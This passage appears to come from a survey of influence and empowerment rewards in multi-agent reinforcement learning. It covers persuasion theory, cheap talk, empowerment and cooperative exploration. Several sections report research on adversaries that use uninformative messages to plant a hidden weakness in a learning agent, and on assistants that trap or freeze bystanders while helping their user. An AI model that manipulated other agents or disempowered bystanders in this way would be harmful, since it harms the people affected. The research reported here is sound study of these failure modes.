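To test the hypothesis, Jaques and colleagues sampled 100 experimental conditions, meaning combinations of settings and random seeds, in Cleanup and Harvest. Agents influenced more by messages also tended to earn more extrinsic reward. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest, so in a linear fit this influence would account for about 45% and 12% of the variation in reward, respectively.

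A correlation across settings and seeds is weak evidence that the messages caused the higher rewards, because agents learn better under some conditions than others. A network that has barely learned gives much the same action probabilities whatever message it receives, so messages hardly influence it, and it also collects few apples. With a better learning rate, the same agent would learn to respond differently to different inputs and would collect more apples. Influence and reward would then rise together even if the messages did nothing to increase reward. Both correlations are statistically significant (p < 0.001), so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but they could still be due to differences in how well the agents learned.

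A stronger test would keep the trained agents fixed, replace their messages with random ones and measure how much reward the listeners lose. Eccles and colleagues similarly replaced messages in Treasure Hunt, and the listener's route changed.

Jaques and colleagues argue that a speaker has nothing to gain from lying, because their agents meet repeatedly and a liar would lose influence over time. They caution that this may not hold when agents meet only once.

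### The judge and the prosecutor

Even a perfectly rational listener can be highly influenced without being helped. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge who wants the correct verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. (At exactly one half she is indifferent, and the model assumes she does what the prosecutor prefers.) With no further information, she acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time.

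The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the result honestly. The judge knows how the investigation works. The prosecutor's best design returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it returns "guilty" for 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent, and clears the other 40. A "guilty" result therefore means an even chance of guilt, which is just enough for a conviction. The judge convicts 60 people although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions. She is right in 70 cases, the same number as if she had heard nothing.

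Under this signal, each result determines the judge's verdict, so the influence reward for a result is −log₂ of the share of cases that end in that verdict. The reward is 0.737 bits for a conviction and 1.322 bits for an acquittal, or 0.971 bits on average. This calculation uses the marginal policy from the viewpoint of the judge, who does not know whether the defendant is guilty. If it instead held the defendant's guilt fixed, the reward would be zero for full disclosure and 0.690 bits for the prosecutor's signal.

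A speaker that maximized only influence would make the judge convict exactly half the time, which gives 1 bit of influence. The table compares four signals. For the last one, it uses the version that helps the judge most.

| Signal | Defendants convicted | Influence | Correct verdicts | Innocent defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0% | 0 bits | 70% | 0% |
| Full disclosure | 30% | 0.881 bits | 100% | 0% |
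| Prosecutor's best | 60% | 0.971 bits | 70% | 43% |
| Most influence | 50% | 1 bit | 80% | 29% |

The judge never does worse with a signal than without one, because she can always ignore the result and acquit. But a more influential signal is not necessarily more useful to her. Full disclosure is the most useful of the signals, yet it has less influence than the prosecutor's signal, which does not help her.

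A signal with the most influence need not help the judge either. For her to be right 80% of the time, it must give the result "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and 20 innocent ones. If it did so for 25 guilty and 25 innocent defendants, the speaker would earn the same influence reward of 1 bit, but the judge would be right only 70% of the time.

The influence reward even gives an honest speaker a reason to become less honest. Under full disclosure, the speaker receives 1.737 bits for saying "guilty" and only 0.515 for saying "innocent", because convictions are rarer. The speaker can gain by calling some innocent defendants guilty, and this incentive disappears only when the two verdicts are equally common.

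Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that if persuasion systematically harms receivers in the real world, limited rationality may be the reason. Agents that learn by trial and error are not rational in the way the judge is, especially early in training.

### Listeners that are still learning

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, replace the rational listener with one that does not know the speaker's strategy and learns from experience. They consider "no-regret" learners, whose average shortfall in reward relative to the best fixed rule for responding to messages shrinks towards zero over a long run. One fixed rule is to ignore every message and always take the same action, so a no-regret listener does at least about as well in the long run as it could have done by ignoring the speaker.

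This guarantee is close to what Jaques and colleagues need, but it applies to the run as a whole, and a speaker can change what its messages mean during the run. In an example from Lin and Chen, the world is in state A or state B with equal probability. The listener can take a safe action that always earns 0, an action that earns a tiny amount in A and loses 1 in B, or an action that earns 1 in B and loses 1 in A.

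For the first half of the run, the speaker sends symbol 1 in state A and symbol 2 in state B, and the listener learns to respond accordingly. Then the speaker swaps the symbols. After each symbol, the listener chooses according to the total each action would have earned so far after that symbol. After symbol 2, it keeps taking the action suited to B, now losing a point each time, because the earlier gains outweigh the new losses until near the end. After symbol 1, it soon switches to the safe action.

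In the second half, the listener thus loses about half a point per round compared with ignoring the speaker. This roughly cancels its earlier gains, so over the whole run it scores about the same as it would have without messages. The speaker's influence hardly falls, staying at about 1 bit per round, because the two symbols are equally common and lead to different actions both before and after the swap. Repeated encounters are therefore not enough to make a misleading speaker lose its influence, at least with this kind of learner.

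Since the influence reward is about the same in both halves, it gives the speaker no reason to make the swap. The speaker's extrinsic reward might give it one, and in the best Harvest setting speakers also learned from extrinsic reward. Lin and Chen conclude that a speaker can sometimes do significantly better with a learner of this kind than with a perfectly rational listener. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (2023) had already reported that a speaker can do much better with a learning listener.

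A stricter kind of learning, called no-swap-regret, prevents this exploitation. The listener also checks, for each action it chose after a symbol, whether another action would have been better on those same occasions. In the example, it would notice that whenever it played safe after symbol 1 in the second half, the action suited to B would have earned a point. Lin and Chen prove that if such a listener has no private information, the speaker's advantage over it shrinks to zero in the long run, even if the speaker knows the listener's algorithm and keeps changing its own strategy. These guarantees apply to particular algorithms, not to the neural networks trained on Cleanup and Harvest.

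### Speakers that plan for the listener's learning

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, tested how much harm uninformative messages can do to a neural network. The listener, called the victim, sees the full state of its environment. The adversary adds a message that depends only on that state, so the message adds no information to what the victim already sees. The adversary cannot change the environment or the rewards, and it cannot see the victim's actions or network.

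The message provably makes no difference to a victim that stores a separate policy for each state in a table and starts out treating all messages alike. A victim whose algorithm is guaranteed to find the best policy will still find it, though the messages may slow it down. Neural networks are vulnerable because what they learn in one situation changes their behaviour in others.

Lu and colleagues trained the adversary by an evolutionary method. They let victims learn from scratch alongside it, measured how well the victims did, and then adjusted the adversary. In Cartpole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, this took more than eight million victims. Victims trained with the adversary's messages did far worse than victims that received random messages or zeros. The messages made learning from the early part of an episode interfere with learning from the later part. When Lu and colleagues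 instead trained the speaker to help, victims learned faster than usual.

In another experiment, the adversary sent messages during training that created a hidden weakness, which it later exploited. The victim, a simulated robot arm, had learned to reach for a blue circle, but the adversary's messages made it reach for a yellow one. The messages were of no use to the arm, yet they influenced it so strongly that the adversary did almost as well as an agent that controlled the arm directly, even though the adversary had never practised on that victim.

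These adversaries could practise on complete training runs, unlike the speakers in Cleanup and Harvest. Lu and colleagues also tried an adversary that learned at the same time as its victim, without planning for how the victim would change, and the victim learned to ignore the channel. Speakers trained with the influence reward also learn alongside their listeners, so this result favours the argument of Jaques and colleagues in their own setting. The argument is less secure when a speaker can learn from many earlier listeners.

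A listener's own information may not protect it either. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) studies a speaker whose listener chooses between two actions and receives information the speaker cannot see. The speaker can learn to persuade the listener by watching only the listener's actions over repeated rounds. The number of exploratory rounds grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though calculating the final strategy takes exponential time.

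### When the listener cannot check a claim

The judge can rely on the prosecutor's report because the law makes him report honestly. Without that obligation, he would announce "guilty" in every case, and she would ignore him. His reports would then be cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) developed the standard theory of cheap talk. In its model, the speaker knows the value of some quantity and wants the listener to act on it, but the two disagree about the best action. In equilibrium, the speaker divides the possible values into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true one.

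In a simple version of this disagreement, from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, the speaker always prefers a somewhat higher action than the listener does. Suppose an apple lies at a random point on a path from 0 to 1, and only the speaker can see it. The listener wants to stop at the apple, but the speaker wants the listener to stop 0.1 past it. Each player's loss is the squared distance between the stopping point and the point that player prefers. The listener could not trust an exact report, because the speaker would gain by exaggerating how far along the apple is.

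The speaker can credibly reveal whether the apple lies before or after 0.3. The listener then goes to the middle of that interval, 0.15 or 0.65. If the apple is exactly at 0.3, the speaker wants the listener to stop at 0.4, which is equally far from both points. The speaker therefore prefers to tell the truth on either side of 0.3. The listener's average squared error falls from 0.083 without the message to 0.031 with it. If the disagreement grows to 0.25 or more, no informative message is credible.

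Crawford and Sobel show that, if the players settle on the equilibrium with the most intervals, the listener does better as the players' preferences become more similar. According to the MIT notes, when interests are completely opposed, cheap talk leaves both players no better or worse off than meaningless messages would. But Kamenica and Gentzkow find that when the speaker must report honestly, closer preferences can lead it to reveal less, because it needs less information to move the listener in the direction it wants.

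Experiments with learning agents broadly agree with the theory. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018) trained agents to divide a set of goods using cheap talk and explicit proposals. Cheap talk helped agents that cared about each other's rewards, but it did not help self-interested agents. According to the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), the self-interested agents coordinated only through their proposals.

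An influence reward changes the speaker's interests, which may explain why it led to more communication in Cleanup and Harvest. A speaker rewarded only for influence, as in the best Cleanup setting, benefits when the listener responds, regardless of where the listener goes. The MIT notes cover speakers whose preferences do not depend on the state of the world. In that case, informative messages can persist only if the speaker is indifferent among all the messages it sends.

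The same can happen in the courtroom if the prosecutor cares only about influence and no law requires honesty. When the judge convicts half the time, both messages give the prosecutor a reward of 1 bit, so it has no reason to prefer either. It could keep giving her useful information, whereas a prosecutor who wanted convictions would not. But it also loses nothing by mislabelling more defendants, as long as it uses both labels equally often and at least half of those it calls guilty really are. If fewer than half are, the judge stops listening and the prosecutor's influence falls to zero.

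### Costs to everyone else

Jaques and colleagues' argument concerns only the listener, but a message can help its listener at the expense of others. Under the prosecutor's best signal, the judge does exactly as well as under silence, but she convicts 43% of innocent defendants instead of none. The most influential signal improves her verdicts, but she still convicts 29% of innocent defendants.

In Harvest, a speaker could direct a listener to the last apple in a patch, which would benefit the listener but harm the group. The speaker would earn an influence reward if the message changed what the listener did. The message would also contribute to a positive correlation between influence and individual reward, so evidence that messages help their listeners does not show that they help the group.

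## Empowerment between agents

An agent earns the influence reward by changing what another agent does, whereas empowerment measures what an agent could change, whether or not it does. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 for a single agent and its surroundings, and later researchers extended it to agents that affect one another.

### Capacity from actions to observations

Empowerment treats the world as a communication channel. The agent puts an action in at one end, and at the other end it receives an observation some time later. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, define empowerment as the capacity of this channel:

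E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where s is the present situation, A is the agent's action and S′ is what it observes afterwards. The maximum is over every possible set of action probabilities, while the world's response to each action stays fixed.

In a deterministic environment, an agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations it can bring about. An agent walled in on all four sides can only stay where it is, so its empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. On an open floor, it can stay or step to any of four neighbouring cells, which gives log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, it can reach only three cells, including its own, which gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

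When actions have random effects, counting the possible outcomes is not enough to measure empowerment. If every action sent the agent to a random cell, the agent could end up in many places but would have no control over which, and its empowerment would be zero. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes empowerment as a combination of variety and controllability. These correspond to the two terms of the mutual information, H(S′) − H(S′ | A). The first term is large when many outcomes are possible, and the second is small when the action determines which of them occurs.

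To measure empowerment over several steps, researchers treat a whole sequence of actions as one action. Two steps on the open floor allow 25 sequences, but these end in only 13 different cells, so two-step empowerment is 3.70 bits. Empowerment can depend heavily on the number of steps. In an example from *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent chooses one of two buttons to press, then chooses again, and a light shows whether the two choices differed. The first press has no effect on the next observation, but the two presses together determine the light, so the agent has 1 bit of empowerment over two steps.

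Each situation has its own empowerment value, so an agent can use empowerment to decide where to go. It calculates the value for each situation it could reach next and picks the action that leads to the highest one. On the grid, it would leave the corner for the open floor. The calculation requires a model of what the agent's actions do, and Salge and colleagues warn that a poor model can mislead the agent. An unexplored area may look like a place where actions have random effects, and the agent will then avoid it instead of learning how it works.

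### What an agent could send and what it sends

The average influence reward is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, so capacity is the highest average influence reward the influencer can earn if the influencee's way of responding stays fixed. In the earlier worked example, the capacity is 0.368 nats (0.531 bits) however often the influencer moves, but the average influence reward reaches that level only if the influencer moves half the time.

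van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, see this as a reason to prefer empowerment. An agent that has found a good policy may need to repeat the same action, and the influence reward then gives it a reason to deviate. Empowerment does not, because the varied actions are hypothetical.

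The advantage depends on how a program calculates the reward. Computing the capacity takes a lot of computation, so many programs instead use the mutual information under the actions the agent actually takes, which can't exceed the capacity. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* calls this on-policy empowerment. An agent trained on it has to vary its behaviour, as it would for the influence reward.

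### A prisoner, a door and four objectives

With two agents, an agent's reward can be based on empowerment in at least four ways. The agent can try to raise its own empowerment or the other agent's, which researchers call altruistic empowerment. It can try to raise its transfer empowerment, the capacity of the channel from its actions to what the other agent later observes or does. It can also try to lower the other agent's empowerment.

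Suppose an agent has the only key to a prisoner's cell. Each turn, the agent acts before the prisoner. If the door is locked, the prisoner stays in the cell whatever it tries. If the door is open, the prisoner can stay or go to any of three places in the yard. The prisoner sees the door and its own position. While the agent has the key, it must stay at the door and can only lock or unlock it. Without the key, it can walk to any of four places. The table gives the values in bits for the next turn, assuming that an agent with the key leaves the door open half the time.

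| What the agent does now | Its own empowerment | The prisoner's empowerment | Its transfer empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocks the door and throws away the key | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Keeps the key | 1 | 1 on average | 1 |
| Locks the door and throws away the key | 2 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes its own empowerment throws away the key and leaves, and its score doesn't depend on whether the prisoner is free. An agent that maximizes the prisoner's empowerment unlocks the door first, and one that minimizes it locks the door first. Transfer empowerment is the only one of the four objectives that requires the agent to keep the key, because without it the agent can't change anything the prisoner sees.

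The prisoner's value in the middle row depends on what the agent will do later. If the agent kept the key, the prisoner would have 2 bits if the door were always left open and none if it were always locked. The agent's transfer empowerment would be 1 bit either way, so it could keep the prisoner locked up for good and still score the maximum. The influence reward would be zero for a door that never opened. To earn it, an agent would have to open and lock the door unpredictably, and the prisoner would have to respond.

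Empowerment also depends on whether the channel ends at the other agent's observations or at its actions. A prisoner that has given up and stays put even when the door is open still sees the door change, so the agent has 1 bit of control over the prisoner's observations but none over its actions.

### Supportive and hostile game characters

Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, combined three of these quantities to control a character in a computer game. Before each move, the character calculates a weighted sum for every action it could take and picks the action with the highest:

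score = α₁ · own empowerment + α₂ · player's empowerment + α₃ · transfer empowerment

This is called coupled empowerment. In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton used it to create companions that support the player, by giving the player's empowerment a positive weight. The 2018 study created enemies by making that weight negative. Its standard weights were −0.5 for the player's empowerment and 0.5 and 0.1 for the other two terms.

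With these weights, the agent in the prison example would score 0 for unlocking the door and throwing away the key, 0.1 for keeping the key, and 1 for locking the door and throwing away the key. If the weight on the prisoner's empowerment were +0.5 instead, the scores would be 2, 1.1 and 1, so the agent would score highest by unlocking the door rather than locking it.

The small weight on transfer empowerment keeps the character near the player. When the character cannot immediately reduce the player's options, it still tries to stay where it can affect what the player perceives, which improves its chances of reducing those options later.

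The character looks only three steps ahead, and an injury may not reduce what a player can do in that time. Guckelsberger and colleagues therefore made actions fail more often as health declines, so that a player at half health succeeds half the time. On the open floor described earlier, this would cut the player's one-step empowerment from 2.32 bits to 1 bit. That drop gives a hostile character a reason to attack the player and a companion a reason to protect them.

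Guckelsberger and colleagues tried the hostile version in a dungeon game with walls, lava, turrets that shoot arrows and tiles that restore health. The player had to reach a goal tile, but the enemy character could not perceive whether the player had won. They report that the character adapted to changes in the level and in its own abilities without any change to the formula. Different weights in the formula produced different kinds of enemy, from opportunists to "super-villains". The study was qualitative, so it shows what behaviour the formula can produce, but not how reliably or whether players enjoy it.

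### Transfer empowerment in cooperative tasks

Van der Heiden and colleagues used empowerment to address a weakness of agents that train together. Such agents may learn to expect particular behaviour from their partners instead of watching what they do, and then fail when a partner changes. The proposed remedy is an added reward for transfer empowerment, measured from one agent's action to another agent's next action:

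E(k → j) = max I(aₖ ; aⱼ | s)

where aₖ is agent k's action and aⱼ is agent j's action one step later. In the communication task, k is a speaker and j is a listener, and the reward trains the listener. It encourages the listener to be easy to influence, whereas the influence reward encourages the speaker to influence it.

To estimate this quantity, a network infers k's action from the states before and after it and from j's response. The estimate is the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true action, minus the logarithm of the probability with which k would have chosen it. If k has four equally likely actions, the estimate is 2 bits when the network always identifies the right one with certainty, and zero when it does no better than chance. An imperfect network underestimates the quantity on average, so the method yields a lower bound.

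Measuring transfer empowerment for every pair of agents requires a lot of computation in large groups, so van der Heiden and colleagues also tried joint empowerment. This treats the group as a single agent and measures the channel capacity from all the agents' combined actions to the next state.

In the first task, the listener must reach a target that only the speaker knows. The easy version has three landmarks and three symbols. The hard version has six landmarks, five symbols and six obstacles that only the speaker can see. In the second task, three agents must spread out over three landmarks without colliding. The comparison methods were the influence reward, DDPG and MADDPG. In DDPG, each agent learns from its own observations, and MADDPG adds a centralized critic. All figures are percentages.

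| Method | Target reached, easy | Target reached, hard | Landmarks covered | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 32.0 | 30.1 | 69.3 | 50.0 |
| MADDPG | 92.0 | 40.5 | 80.5 | 53.3 |
| Influence reward | 88.0 | 31.5 | 61.9 | 70.3 |
| Transfer empowerment | 91.1 | 61.1 | 89.9 | 43.3 |
| Joint empowerment | – | – | 95.9 | 13.3 |

Transfer empowerment made no difference in the easy task, where MADDPG already did well. In the hard task, it raised the success rate by half and reduced the share of episodes in which the listener hit an obstacle from 49% to 31%. Joint empowerment reduced collisions in the second task by about three-quarters compared with MADDPG. This is probably because agents that crowd together have less room to manoeuvre, which lowers the group's capacity.

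In a third task, three simulated cars had to share a road. Joint empowerment reduced the collision rate from MADDPG's 12.7% to 5.6% at junctions, and from 31.9% to 12.4% on roads with obstacles. Van der Heiden and colleagues did not test transfer empowerment on this task.

These results support the view that empowerment is useful in fully cooperative tasks, where all agents share one reward. They are weaker evidence for the original claim about changing partners, because the agents never met partners they had not trained with. The influence reward did poorly, but all methods used the same settings, taken from earlier work on MADDPG, and these may not have suited the influence reward.

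### Other agents as noise

Empowerment can also shape a group in which no agent has any interest in the others. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* models such a group as an interference channel, a concept from radio communication theory. Each agent's actions are a signal sent to its own future state, and the other agents' actions also reach that state as noise.

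In the simplest case, with one quantity to control, an agent's empowerment in bits is

E = ½ log₂ [ 1 + signal / (sensor noise + interference) ]

Here the signal is the variation the agent's own actions can cause, and the interference is the variation other agents' actions cause. With a signal of 15 and sensor noise of 1, the agent has 2 bits of empowerment. If a neighbour adds interference of 4, this falls to 1 bit.

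How much an agent interferes with the others depends on how it would use its own channel, so no agent's empowerment can be calculated alone. The method first estimates how small changes in each agent's actions would alter every agent's later state. Each agent in turn finds the best way to distribute limited effort over its possible actions, treating the others' current choices as fixed. The agents repeat this until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where none can gain by changing its choice alone. Each agent then takes the action that most increases its empowerment. The approximation makes the calculation manageable for large groups with continuous movements, but it assumes that the effects of actions simply add up.

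The first experiment used two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent could turn only its own hinge, and its objective was only to control its own angle. When one agent was much stronger, it usually swung upright and stayed there, while the tendon held the weaker one down. When their strengths were similar, both could end up upright together. Neither agent's objective included the other, although the result looks like cooperation. Each agent generally had less empowerment when both were upright than a dominant agent had when it held the other down.

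In a variation, the right agent maximized the left agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left pendulum then reached the upright position over a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it could not have risen by itself.

The second experiment simulated a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn the way their neighbours were heading. With this tendency alone, the flock soon moved in one direction, and its members lost control over their headings because their neighbours kept turning them back. When each agent also steered to maximize its own empowerment, the flock split into two bands moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

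In a group of 100 agents, the experimenters picked one as the leader and had the others maximize its empowerment. The leader moved against the flock while the rest lined up with one another. The leader's empowerment increased, but the others gave up their freedom of direction. All these groups had no task beyond maximizing empowerment, so the experiments show which patterns the objective can produce but not whether it would help a group do useful work.

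### Full empowerment from random echoes

Two agents can earn reward by exchanging arbitrary symbols. In an example from *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, one agent sends a random symbol and the other repeats it, and then they swap roles.

With eight symbols, the sender's next observation has an entropy of 3 bits, because all eight are equally likely to come back. Knowing what the sender sent removes all of this uncertainty, so the mutual information is also 3 bits, the most that eight symbols allow. Both agents earn it in turn. Any code that gives each symbol its own reply works equally well, even if the reply isn't an exact copy and the symbols don't refer to anything.

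An agent rewarded for the true capacity would not need to send the symbols. It would have 3 bits of empowerment as long as its partner would echo whatever it sent. An agent trained on on-policy empowerment has to keep sending them, and its reward is highest when they are completely random.

The paper suggests making actions use up energy, so that agents cannot exchange symbols forever. It also notes that agents might then not reply, which would lower their partners' empowerment. It proposes experiments on such limits but reports no results. A task reward can also help, because agents that echo each other have less time to collect apples, but this depends on how the designer weights each reward.

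### Assistants that raise a person's empowerment

Altruistic empowerment is useful for machines that help people. An assistant usually has to work out what a person wants, and may get it wrong. If it instead gives the person more control over what happens next, it may help with many possible goals without knowing which one the person has. Du and colleagues (2020) and Myers and colleagues (2024) trained assistants on approximations of a person's empowerment, and Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) used a simpler measure of the choices open to another agent.

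However, a person can gain control over things they don't care about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant can provide one of two interfaces for three steps. The first is a board with seven switches that affect nothing else. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are eight options per step and 8³ = 512 possible sequences of events, which gives the person an empowerment of 9 bits.

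The second interface lets the person reach any one of four goals at the first, second or third step, or reach none. This makes 13 possible sequences of events, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximizes the person's empowerment therefore prefers the useless board to the second interface. With more switches or more steps, the difference in empowerment can grow without limit.

Mutual information also ignores which outcome belongs to which goal. Suppose a person wants one of two outcomes, and an interface produces the one they want 90% of the time and neither outcome the rest of the time. If someone swaps the two outcomes and the person keeps using the interface as before, they never get the outcome they want. But an observer can infer the person's goal from the outcome just as well, so the mutual information between goal and outcome is 0.9 bits in both cases.

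Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure based on how likely a person is to achieve each goal on a list of goals they might have. They prove that a high enough score on this measure guarantees a minimum level of empowerment, but that no amount of empowerment guarantees that the person can achieve any goal on the list. However, the designer must supply the list, which empowerment was meant to avoid. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that either measure is a safe objective for an AI system.

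### Bystanders who lose control

An assistant that helps its user can take control away from other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a user, a bystander and an assistant on a 5 by 5 grid. The user and the bystander walk towards goals that reappear elsewhere once reached, and boxes can block their way. The assistant learns to help the user, and nothing in its reward refers to the bystander.

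Yang and colleagues estimate an agent's empowerment by simulating three steps many times. They start with each possible action, let everyone move at random afterwards, and measure how much information the first action gives about where the agent ends up. This is the mutual information for equally likely actions, not the full capacity. They say an assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander has less empowerment over an episode than it would with an assistant that acts at random.

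They tested assistants with four levels of ability, using 100 random layouts for each. One kind of assistant maximized the user's empowerment, and the other worked towards the user's inferred goal. The table shows the percentage of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Pursues user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
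| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

One assistant harmed the bystander by pushing boxes towards the bystander's goal and then standing on it for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner, because freeing it never benefited the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when it tried to move near the user.

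Empowerment was the less harmful objective at every level of ability, though the difference was statistically significant only for the two assistants that could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-directed assistant freezes the bystander because the bystander's movements get in the user's way. The assistant that maximizes empowerment already accounts for random movements by the bystander when it calculates the user's options, so it gains less by stopping them. The comparison with a random assistant may also matter, because a random assistant that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do so, which makes it easier for a trained assistant to look harmless.

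The percentages measure how often bystanders lost control but not how much they lost, since any drop counts. They also come from layouts in which the user starts in a spot that boxes can block, on a small grid where agents easily get in each other's way. The results show that the problem can arise without any hostile objective, but not how common it would be elsewhere.

To remedy this, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This sum differs from the joint empowerment of van der Heiden and colleagues, which measures what all the agents can do together. Yang and colleagues used 110 further layouts, and in 106 of them an assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander. Maximizing the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. Across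 the 106 layouts, the bystander collected more reward, but the user collected significantly less.

The assistant also has to know what actions each bystander could take, which is harder with more bystanders. Someone has to decide how much each person's empowerment should count. Yang and colleagues gave the user and the bystander equal weight, but a person who buys an assistant may not want it to give strangers the same weight as them.

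## Using influence to explore together

In some team tasks, no agent earns any reward until one of them has changed what another can do. *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses an example called Pass. Two agents start on the left side of a 30-by-30 grid, separated from the right side by a wall with one door. There is a switch on each side, and the door is open only while an agent stands on one of them. The team earns 1,000 points when both agents are on the right, and nothing before that. One agent therefore has to hold the door open from the left while the other walks through, finds the second switch and lets the first one in.

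Agents that are each curious only about their own observations rarely find this solution. After a few visits, the left switch is no longer new to the agent standing on it, so the agent wanders off and the door shuts. The unexplored cells are on the far side, and only the agent that goes through gets a curiosity reward for seeing them. Jiang, Ding and Lu (2024), in *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing*, trained agents of this kind on Pass and two harder door tasks, and the agents solved none of the three.

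Agents that explore separately also repeat combinations of actions they have already tried. Two agents with five actions each have 25 combinations. If they choose at random, they need about 95 steps on average to try them all, compared with 25 if they coordinate. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2021) prove in *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that trying all m combinations at random takes m · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) steps on average.

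### Influence on transitions

The influence reward measures a change in what the influencee chooses to do, such as heading for the door because it saw the influencer go to the switch. Wang and colleagues measure a change in the influencee's transition, the move from one state to the next after it has chosen. For example, the influencee steps into the doorway and gets through because the influencer is on the switch.

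Their first method is called exploration via information-theoretic influence (EITI). It gives the influencer

EITI reward = log [ p(s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) ]

where s₁ and a₁ are the influencer's state and action, s₂ and a₂ are the influencee's, and s₂′ is the influencee's next state. The top of the fraction is the probability of that next state given what both agents were doing. The bottom is its probability given only the influencee's own state and action, averaged over what the influencer tends to be doing at such times.

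Suppose the influencer is on the switch 10% of the times the influencee tries the door. When the influencee gets through, the influencer receives ln(1/0.1) = 2.303 nats. When the influencer is elsewhere and the door stays shut, the influencer's reward is ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 nats, because the influencer's absence also helps to predict the result. As with the influence reward, the rarer outcome gives the larger reward, so the reward for holding the door open shrinks as the agents learn to do it routinely.

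On average, the EITI reward equals the mutual information between the influencee's next state and the influencer's state and action, given the influencee's own state and action. The reward is zero when the influencer's state and action make no difference to the influencee's next state. It is also zero when the influencer only changes which action the influencee chooses, such as getting it to turn left, because the formula takes that action as given. Each agent also receives the team's reward and a curiosity reward proportional to 1/√N on its Nth visit to a state.

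### The value of interaction

A door to an empty room earns the same EITI reward as a door to the goal. The second method of Wang and colleagues, exploration via decision-theoretic influence (EDTI), replaces information with the value of interaction. This is the difference between the return the influencee can expect given what the influencer is doing and the return it could expect on average over what the influencer might be doing:

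value of interaction = average of { r₂(s, a) − r₂(s₂, a₂) + γ · [ 1 − p(s₂′ | s₂, a₂) / p(s₂′ | s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) ] · V₂(s′) }

Here r₂(s, a) is the influencee's immediate reward given both agents' states and actions, and r₂(s₂, a₂) is the same reward averaged over what the influencer might be doing. V₂(s′) is the influencee's expected return from s′ onward. All three include the influencee's curiosity reward.

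The bracket contains the same two probabilities as EITI. In the door example it equals 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 when the influencee gets through. If the influencee can expect a return of 100 on the far side, holding the door is worth about 90, ignoring the discount. With no expected return there, the value drops to zero, although EITI would still give 2.303 nats.

The value of interaction is zero if the influencer affects neither the influencee's next state nor its immediate reward. In training, Wang and colleagues replace the difference in immediate rewards with the influencee's whole curiosity reward, because they prove that subtracting the average does not change the direction of learning. The influencer can therefore receive a little of this reward even when it has no effect, until the influencee's curiosity fades.

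Filtering out pointless interactions takes time for the same reason. Early in training, entering any unexplored room earns a curiosity reward, so every door seems valuable. As the rooms become familiar, V₂ depends mainly on extrinsic reward, and only doors that lead to it stay valuable. Later cooperative methods, including SCIC, PMIC and Yu and colleagues' MAGIC, select which influence to reward in other ways.

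Wang and colleagues tested the filter in Secret Room, where a switch in a large room opens the doors to three small rooms. Each small room has a switch for its own door, and only one of the small rooms contains the goal. Of the six pairings of a switch with a door, two are useful. After 7,400 training updates, EITI still rewarded influence at all three doors about equally, whereas EDTI clearly favoured those two pairings and learned the task better. The filter is a disadvantage when there is nothing to filter out. In Pass, the EITI rewards picked out the switches and the door within 100 updates, while the EDTI rewards took up to 2,100.

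Wang and colleagues tried a simpler design that adds the influencee's expected return directly to the influencer's reward. This confused the agents, because that return also changes with what the influencee discovers by itself.

### How well EITI and EDTI work

Wang and colleagues compared EITI and EDTI with eleven other methods, including the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues with curiosity added. In Pass, that method did not learn to get both agents through the door. Only three of the eleven did, and they learned more slowly than EITI and EDTI.

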